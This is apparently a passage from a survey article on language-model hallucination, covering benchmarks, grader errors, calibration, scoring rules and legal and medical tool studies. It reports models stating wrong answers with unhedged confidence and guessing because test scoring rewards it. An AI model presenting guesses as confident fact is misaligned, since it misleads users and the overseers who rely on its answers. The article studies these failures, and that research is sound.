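| Listing more items than exist | 1,084 | Each listed item | Fixed lists |

On average, 4 to 86 per cent of the units in GPT-4's answers were false, depending on the task. GPT-3.5 was about as factual overall as GPT-4 on tasks that have an answer, but GPT-4 was better at declining impossible tasks. Even the best model answered 29 per cent of the prompts it should have declined. A model's rank on one task was often a poor guide to its rank on another. GPT-3.5 was just as uneven on other tests, solving more than half of the GSM8K mathematics problems but recalling almost none of the article titles in Med-HALT.

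In the reference task, Ravichander and colleagues ask models for papers that support a false claim, for example that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. They count a title as a hallucination if the index does not contain it. A real paper passes even if it contradicts the claim, so the task measures fabricated references but not the misuse of real ones.

Other tests of references count different failures as errors. Niimi's list of 100 references from GPT-4.1 has an error rate of 17 per cent if only nonexistent papers count and 85 per cent if any mistake does. When GPT-3.5 named a case as one cited in a court opinion, it was wrong more than nine times in ten, but some of those cases may exist and not be cited in that opinion. A fabrication rate is therefore usually lower than the share of references a reader could not rely on.

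Ravichander and colleagues also searched large public collections of training text for the sources of some errors. The names of nonexistent software packages often appeared there word for word. The text often contained the right answer when models made false statements about where US senators had studied. Two uses with the same error rate can therefore need different remedies.

The study combines accuracy and abstention in a *utility score*. On a task that has an answer, a response's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and an abstention scores zero. An abstention therefore scores the same as a response in which every fact is false, so the score rewards guessing.

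### Why summaries have lower rates

Error rates for summaries are usually far below those for questions answered from memory, because the model can restate facts from the supplied text instead of recalling them. Web search had a similar effect on the biographies. PerplexityAI searched before answering, and 12 per cent of its claims were unsupported, compared with 32 per cent for ChatGPT. But a larger share of its claims were irrelevant, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

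The standard also differs. Graders check a summary against its article, so a mistake copied from the article does not count as an error.

The software company Vectara runs a public leaderboard of hallucination in summaries and uses a model to grade them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it under factuality alongside AA-Omniscience, which tests models' knowledge without giving them documents. The leaderboard helps a developer choose a model for summarizing articles, but it is little evidence of whether that model will correctly answer a user's question about an article it hasn't been given.

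### When the grader is wrong

Most large studies use automatic graders because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, and the graders' mistakes affect the published rates. Min and colleagues showed this by having ChatGPT check the facts in biographies it had written. Without access to Wikipedia, it marked 90 per cent of the facts as true, although human annotators had found support for only 58 per cent. With passages from Wikipedia in the prompt, it marked 65 per cent as true.

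A different automatic method, built on the first Llama model, gave 58.7 per cent, almost exactly the human figure. Min and colleagues found, however, that ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts. The Llama method's total was close because its false alarms and missed errors happened to cancel out. A method that produces an accurate total may therefore be a poor choice for flagging particular sentences to a tool's users.

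Summaries are especially hard to check for hallucinations. *FaithBench* (2024) collected human judgements of summaries by ten models, including GPT-3.5 and a Llama 3.1 model, and found that automatic detectors were right only about half the time. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested newer detectors on the same summaries. It reported *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of faithful ones it passes, so guessing gives 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini did best at 84.0 per cent, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 77.5 and Llama 3.1 8B reached 60.8.

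These figures understate how well the graders do on ordinary summaries, because *FaithBench* chose the 75 articles from Vectara's leaderboard on which existing detectors disagreed most. Readers also do not always agree that a summary contains a hallucination, so *FaithBench* added the labels "questionable" and "benign".

Grader errors distort low rates much more than high ones. Suppose a grader correctly classifies 84 per cent of hallucinated summaries and 84 per cent of faithful ones. If 70 per cent of a model's summaries contain a hallucination, the measured rate will be about 64 per cent. If only 5 per cent do, the measured rate will be about 19 per cent, because the grader wrongly flags 16 per cent of the many faithful summaries. The GPT-3.5 grader in the nine-use study matched human judgements on 91 of 100 facts from summaries. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a rate of 10 per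 cent from one of 60, but not to rank two models whose rates differ by a point or two.

### Where models stood in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They gave the models no search tools and told them in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. A Google model graded the replies as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

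The company uses *hallucination rate* to mean the rate per failure, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully correct. Its main score, the *Omniscience Index*, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model in the example of 100 questions would have a hallucination rate of 75 per cent and an index of 30. A model that abstained from every question would have an index of 0, which would have ranked fourth in November 2025.

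Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, uses the same formulas on a harder set of questions. The other rates can be calculated from the published scores, though rounding in those scores could shift the results by a few points. In the table, the rate per attempt leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per failure |
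|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

In 2025, GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, although the two models were wrong about equally often when they did answer. Haiku's rate was lower because it declined to answer most of the questions it could not answer correctly. A year later, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but its hallucination rate was about 69 per cent because most of its few failures were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

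The best index score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54 in October 2026. The real improvement is larger than this, because the new version of the test drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The questions are still much harder than ordinary ones. The original set was meant to test facts that only an expert would know, so a 5 per cent error rate on this test does not predict the rate in everyday use.

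Llama 3.1 405B did well on the 2025 index, ranking above newer models that were more capable in general, such as Grok 4 Fast. Jackson and colleagues placed it among the models that had lower accuracy but for which a smaller share of failures were wrong answers. They suggest that such models suit tools that can look up what the model doesn't know.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in October 2026, at 4 per cent. Artificial Analysis did not list it among the top three models on the index, where the third-placed model scored 46. Together with the formulas, these figures imply that it answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

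## Why wrong answers sound confident

Readers can judge a model's confidence only from its wording, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. None of the replies included any sign that another attempt would produce a different date.

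### Probability, stated confidence and tone

The word "confidence" can refer to three different things:

- The *probability* of an answer comes from the model's calculation. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- *Stated confidence* is a figure the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%". The model writes this figure as it writes any other text, so it need not match the probability.
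- *Tone* is the wording of the answer, including hedges such as "I think" and emphatic words such as "definitely".

DeepSeek-V3 apparently spread its probability over many dates, yet it stated each one without hedging. A false sentence can also have a high probability. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before. A true answer can have a low probability because the total is split among different wordings of the same fact, such as "Perkins" and "His surname is Perkins".

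### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 80 per cent. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures how far a model is from this ideal. Researchers sort its answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

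ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

where n(b) is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Answers in group | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 40 (80%) | 0.15 |
| 30 | 70% | 18 (60%) | 0.10 |
| 20 | 40% | 8 (40%) | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.105.

A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model that gets every answer wrong has an ECE of zero if its confidence is always zero. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence helps a reader find the errors. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives 60 per cent confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right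 and wrong answers.

Another measure, AUROC, captures this ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

### Calibration on legal questions

In their study of American case law, Dahl and colleagues estimated each model's confidence by asking a question ten more times at a temperature of 1 and counting how many replies matched its answer at a temperature of 0. Their figures estimate the probability that a model gives a particular answer and do not measure its stated confidence or tone. The second column of figures shows the error after they fitted a correction to the confidence values.

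| Model | ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

All four models were overconfident. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 10 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and about 42 points for Llama 2. Llama 2 must therefore have repeated many of its false answers across the ten attempts. GPT-4 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 but was worse calibrated, so how often it repeated an answer was a less reliable sign that the answer was right. Calibration was also worse for the lower courts and the more complex questions.

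The correction helped Llama 2 mainly by pushing all its confidence values below 30 per cent. Such low values are appropriate for a model that was usually wrong, but a tool using them would have no answers it could present with confidence.

Chat training may cause some of this overconfidence. OpenAI's multiple-choice results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. The base model only had to choose among the letters A to D, so the result may not extend to open-ended questions.

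### What models state when asked

Xiong and colleagues prompted GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama, to give a confidence figure with each answer. The questions covered arithmetic, common sense, dates, law and business ethics. The figures were mostly between 80 and 100 per cent and usually multiples of five, much like the figures people give. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, accuracy was far below the stated confidence at every level.

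The researchers also tried prompts based on ways of questioning people:

- One asked the model to reason step by step before giving its confidence.
- Another put the model's answer to it in a new conversation and asked how likely it was to be correct.
- A third asked for a confidence figure for each step and multiplied the figures together.
- A fourth, which Tian and colleagues devised in 2023, asked for several guesses and a probability for each, which reminds the model that other answers are possible.

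Suitable prompts greatly reduced calibration error, but the models were still poor at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, especially on questions that required professional knowledge. In one comparison, methods that used the model's internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.605, against 0.522 for methods that used only its text, so neither would be much help to someone deciding which answers to check.

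Models were still overconfident on very hard questions in 2025. According to Kalai and colleagues, most models had calibration errors above 70 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and all reported accuracy scores were below 30 per cent.

### Guesses written as plain statements

Users seldom ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, so they usually have only its tone to judge by. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined the tone of five open-weight models, none of them Llama. They asked 142 factual questions, each both in full and with a key detail removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

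When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34 per cent of the time. They answered the rest, and 52 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with 39 per cent of answers to the complete questions. Only about 6 per cent of the answers to incomplete questions named the person or thing the model had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing.

Across both versions, 75 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Most of these were ordinary statements, and only 2 per cent of all wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Wrong answers therefore usually sound confident because they are worded as plainly as right ones.

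The models hedged 25 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent, so a hedge was some indication of error. But tone distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56), because most errors had no hedge. The models hedged 27 per cent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22 per cent of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

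These figures depend on the instructions and the classification. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and they did not count words such as "likely" and "generally" as hedges. Fourteen questions also referred to answer options that the models could not see. Excluding those questions lowered the error rates to 34 and 49 per cent, but the gap between the two versions remained.

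Human preferences may partly explain why wrong answers sound confident. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer. People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the reward model learns this preference. Training then favours responses that sound confident, whether or not they are true.

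### When wrong answers replaced abstentions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models of different sizes, some trained to follow instructions and some not. Ten were GPT models, from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4, including the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten more were Llama models: four from the first generation, three Llama 2 base models and their three chat versions. The other twelve were six base models from BLOOM, an open family from the BigScience research project, and their six instruction-trained versions.

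The researchers wrote or adapted 15 natural phrasings for each of five problem sets and tested the models on every problem in all 15 phrasings.

| Set | Problems | Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
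| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, some at graduate level | Human ratings |
| Transformations | 730 | Edit or reformat supplied information, such as a list of drugs | Length of the text and amount of change |

The models produced about 4.2 million responses at a temperature of 0. Software rules classified each one as correct, incorrect or "avoidant". The avoidant class is broader than abstention, because it includes refusals and text that does not answer the question.

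Larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers. But the later GPT models gave far more incorrect answers than the early ones, because avoidant responses became much rarer. Avoidant responses increased slightly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The Llama models changed in the same direction, but less sharply.

Zhou and colleagues compared the Llama and BLOOM base models with their further-trained versions to separate the effects of size and training. The further-trained versions avoided questions much less often and gave more incorrect answers. Larger models gave more correct answers but not fewer incorrect ones. Incorrect answers therefore made up a growing share of the responses that were either incorrect or avoided the question, which is the same measure AA-Omniscience uses.

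Many of the early models' avoidant responses were irrelevant text, which a user would recognise as useless, so these results do not show that those models could identify questions they couldn't answer. When the trained models avoided a question, they more often replied that they didn't know. Training reduced the number of obvious failures, but many of the remaining failures looked like genuine answers.

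### Easy questions and hard ones

An ideal model would abstain more as questions became harder. To test whether real models do, Zhou and colleagues asked people how hard the problems seemed and put all five problem sets on a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. The models made more errors on harder problems, so human expectations were a useful guide to accuracy. But abstention rose only weakly with difficulty, and in only a few cases.

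The models also failed on easy problems. Even at the lowest level of difficulty, no Llama model got 60 per cent of answers right after scores on the science questions were adjusted for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on problems of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions. Success on a hard problem did not guarantee success on an easy one, although a person who sees a model add two 50-digit numbers correctly may reasonably trust it with four-digit ones.

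Question phrasing mattered less for chat models than for base models, but it still changed some answers. A few phrasings gave better results on hard problems and worse results on easy ones. Someone who tested prompts only on hard problems could therefore choose one that leads to more mistakes on easy problems.

### People who checked the answers

In a second survey, participants saw models' responses and marked each one "correct", "incorrect", "avoidant" or "unsure". The most dangerous mistake was accepting a wrong answer as correct. Participants rarely did this on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where they could check the answer by adding the numbers or comparing the letters. In the other three sets, Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which participants checked answers reliably.

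People could recognise which problems were hard, but participants did not reject more answers as the problems became harder. The researchers conclude that relying on human oversight of these models is hazardous where the truth is critical. For a tool's designers, the practical question is whether users can verify an answer from the screen or need outside knowledge.

Most participants were not experts, so the survey provides little evidence of how well a doctor would check a medical answer. The researchers acknowledge this limit and two others. They did not know how often real users choose each phrasing, and they left out models that use external tools or advanced reasoning techniques.

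They later reported the same problems in three models released in 2024: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The notes to their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *llm-reliability*, include this result but give no figures. The pattern can change, however. By October 2026, few of Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on AA-Omniscience were wrong answers.

### How scoring can reward guessing

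Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because of how researchers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever a model has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4 and an answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and models, which the paper argues gives a model that guesses an advantage at each stage.

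A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Better choice |
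|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 | Answer |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above about 67 per cent confidence. The version published in 2026 corrects it to 3. It also describes an equivalent rule in which a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention earns 0.75 points.

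The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models from 2025 on the factual questions in SimpleQA. The table gives their results as percentages, and then the scores calculated from them, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
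| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. GPT-5-mini does better under either penalty, but both models would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

Penalizing errors is an old idea, and some school exams do it. The new proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. This would apply to the main tests as well as to hallucination tests.

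### Objections to the scoring argument

The argument shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of models' guessing those tests cause. Developers can penalise errors during training, whatever public tests reward. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, although the leading tests gave it no credit for abstaining. People's preference for confident answers would also encourage guessing, even if every public test changed its scoring.

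A stated penalty also helps only if the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at 3 and 9 points all four still had negative scores because they kept answering questions they were too unlikely to get right. Stating the penalty did not fix this overconfidence, though better incentives might encourage developers to fix it.

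The researchers acknowledge other difficulties. Real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test that gives a confidence threshold is less like ordinary use. The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the situation, since an invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. And sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

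### Comparing repeated answers

A tool can check for uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times. If the model lacks the fact, its answers often differ, as DeepSeek-V3's dates did. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such answers as arbitrary and as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

Different wordings complicate the comparison. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. *Semantic entropy*, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect hallucinations in 2024, deals with this by first grouping the answers by meaning. It then measures how widely they are spread:

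H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If five have one meaning, three another and two a third, H is about 1.5. If all ten differ, H reaches its maximum of about 3.3. A tool could withhold an answer or add a warning when H is above a chosen level.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler check on SimpleQA in February 2026. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the software kept the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

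| Model | Correct without the check | Correct with it | Wrong without the check | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It requires two answers and a comparison for every question, which makes the tool slower and more expensive.

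The wrong answers that remain are mostly ones the model gave consistently, such as common misconceptions. Dahl and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers and found that Llama 2 had a calibration error of 0.421 on legal questions. A tool that treated agreement as evidence of truth would have passed many false answers from Llama 2 on those questions. Disagreement is a good reason to doubt an answer, but agreement does not replace checking it against a source.

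### Training models to abstain

Developers can also try to train the model itself to abstain. Dahl and colleagues note that if a model's confidence were reliable, further training could teach it to withhold low-confidence answers. A model as badly calibrated as Llama 2 would still give many wrong answers with high confidence. The training therefore has to improve the model's calibration as well as teach it to say "I don't know".

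Two models from the same company can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini left 63 per cent of questions unanswered, while o4-mini left 3 per cent. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was less than five percentage points lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any training method, because the models differ in other ways.

Kalai and colleagues also told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini then answered nearly everything. Its share of correct answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent, while its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right, so it had withheld few correct answers by abstaining. A single instruction in a tool's prompt can therefore undo most of a model's caution.

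For specialised tools in fields such as medicine, Zhou and colleagues suggest using models that can decline a question, or a second AI system that rejects doubtful answers. They propose training these systems on records of which problems people find hard and which wrong answers people fail to notice. The aim would be to decline the right number of questions, since a tool that declines too many it could have answered correctly is of little use.

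## How errors enter and leave a deployed tool

Most people use language models through a *deployed tool*, a product that shows a model's output to its users. The tool's software adds instructions to the user's question, often fetches documents, and may check or reformat the answer before displaying it. Each stage can remove errors or add them, so a tool's error rate can differ greatly from the model's.

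### From question to displayed answer

| Stage | Errors it can remove | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the operator, who runs the tool | Guesses, if the model must abstain when unsure | Guesses, if the model must not hedge or leave gaps |
| Retrieval | Errors from missing or outdated knowledge | Errors from irrelevant, outdated or false documents |
| Model | Errors in a document, if the model disregards them | Invented facts, misreadings and false inferences |
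| Automatic checks | Citations of nonexistent documents | False alarms that block correct answers |
| Display | Errors that users find by following links | Missing citations and misleading signs of reliability |

An error can pass through all five stages. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked legal research tools when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. The US Supreme Court abandoned that standard in 2022, when it overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Lexis+ AI, a tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, answered as if the standard still applied. It relied on a description of *Casey* in a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* is real and no court has overturned it, so checking that the citation exists would not have caught the error. The tool also displayed a favourable symbol beside the citation.

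Operators' instructions can have a large effect on errors. For example, asking GPT-5-mini for its best guess led it to give false answers where it would otherwise have declined to answer.

Automatic checks miss errors and flag correct text. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which they had inserted citation errors. GPT-5 caught 84.4 per cent of the errors when it could work through each excerpt in several steps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 55.0 per cent. These figures imply that about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, which would slow down a tool that checked every answer this way.

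A check can also hide evidence of an error. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters tool, sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written its answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw marks as bad law. This would remove the citation that could have shown the user that the rule was outdated.

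The software around a model can lose the model's correct answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested a program that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. GPT-4 correctly worked out that two people were both Democrats, but the program displayed an error message because the model had not used the required format.

### Three ways retrieval fails

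**The tool fetches the wrong document.** Retrieval software usually looks for text that resembles the question, but that text may not answer it. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI supplied a real decision by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's surname was Luther. Some questions also require legal reasoning before the search. Whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, for example, depended on the law of negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters tool, fetched documents about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases.

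**The model misreads the right document.** Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. This kind of error is a reasoning hallucination.

**The citation is real but does not support the claim.** Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's Supreme Court had struck it down. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that graders should check that a source exists and that it supports the claim for the relevant court, place and date. To find this kind of error, a reader has to open and understand the cited case.

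### Legal research tools sold as reliable

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly in advance so they could not choose them after seeing the answers. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular place or time, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 with false premises.

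The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and to Westlaw's tool in late May. They graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. It counted as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave correct information without a citation. Another grader checked 48 answers and agreed with the original grades 85.4 per cent of the time.

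| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were wrong or wrongly sourced. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

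LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, with no documents to consult, hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33 per cent. It appears to run on GPT-4, so this is the closest comparison between a tool and its bare model. On these figures, the rest of the tool removed less than a quarter of the hallucinations. The true reduction may be even smaller, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably encouraged it to guess.

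The three tools also failed for different reasons. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinated answers. Some answers had more than one cause.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool did not find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
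| The model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often found relevant documents and then misread them. The researchers had to infer these causes, because they could see which documents each tool fetched but not which passages reached the model.

### How the vendors replied

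Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. They had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's legal guides and is not meant for researching cases and statutes. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the Stanford team replied that the company had refused its requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

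In June 2024 Thomson Reuters reported that the Westlaw tool was about 90 per cent accurate in the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company wrote that the Stanford test included kinds of questions its customers rarely or never ask. It also wrote that its products could be more explicit about their limits.

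Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, and they do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. Even by the company's figure, about one answer in ten is inaccurate.

LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company said it promised real linked citations, "not perfection". The undue burden answer is consistent with that promise, because *Reynolds* is a real case. LexisNexis also released a new version of the tool in late April 2024, after the researchers had finished testing the old one.

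The 2024 rates are now out of date. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a test in which legal and general AI matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on legal research. But errors still reach courts. In April 2026 a US appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*.

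### Medical references from six chatbots

In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024) compared the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT with five other chatbots. They gave each chatbot ten prompts on topics such as asthma and septic shock, and asked for ten references per prompt.

Each reference received a score from 0 to 11. Errors in the title, authors, journal or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) added two points each. A wrong date, a bad link and an off-topic paper added one point each. Missing details also counted as errors. The last three columns of the table show the number of references.

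| Chatbot | References supplied | Median score | Wrong title | Wrong authors | Off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 100 | 11 | 82 | 89 | 77 |
| Bing | 70 | 11 | 46 | 65 | 50 |
| Perplexity | 95 | 7 | 41 | 74 | 63 |
| Elicit | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SciSpace | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Google's Bard, the sixth chatbot, supplied no references. The score is a measure of severity, not a percentage. A median of 11 means that at least half of a chatbot's references were wrong in every respect. Aljamaan and colleagues cite fabrication rates from Walters and Wilder (2023), who found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55 per cent of its citations and GPT-4 had invented 18 per cent.

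Elicit and SciSpace are search tools for scientific papers, so they can copy a paper's details from a database. ChatGPT 3.5 had to generate them from its training, even though the prompt told it to begin by searching PubMed. Bing and Perplexity could search the web but still made many errors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the chatbots used different models and the researchers did not test any model without its search tool.

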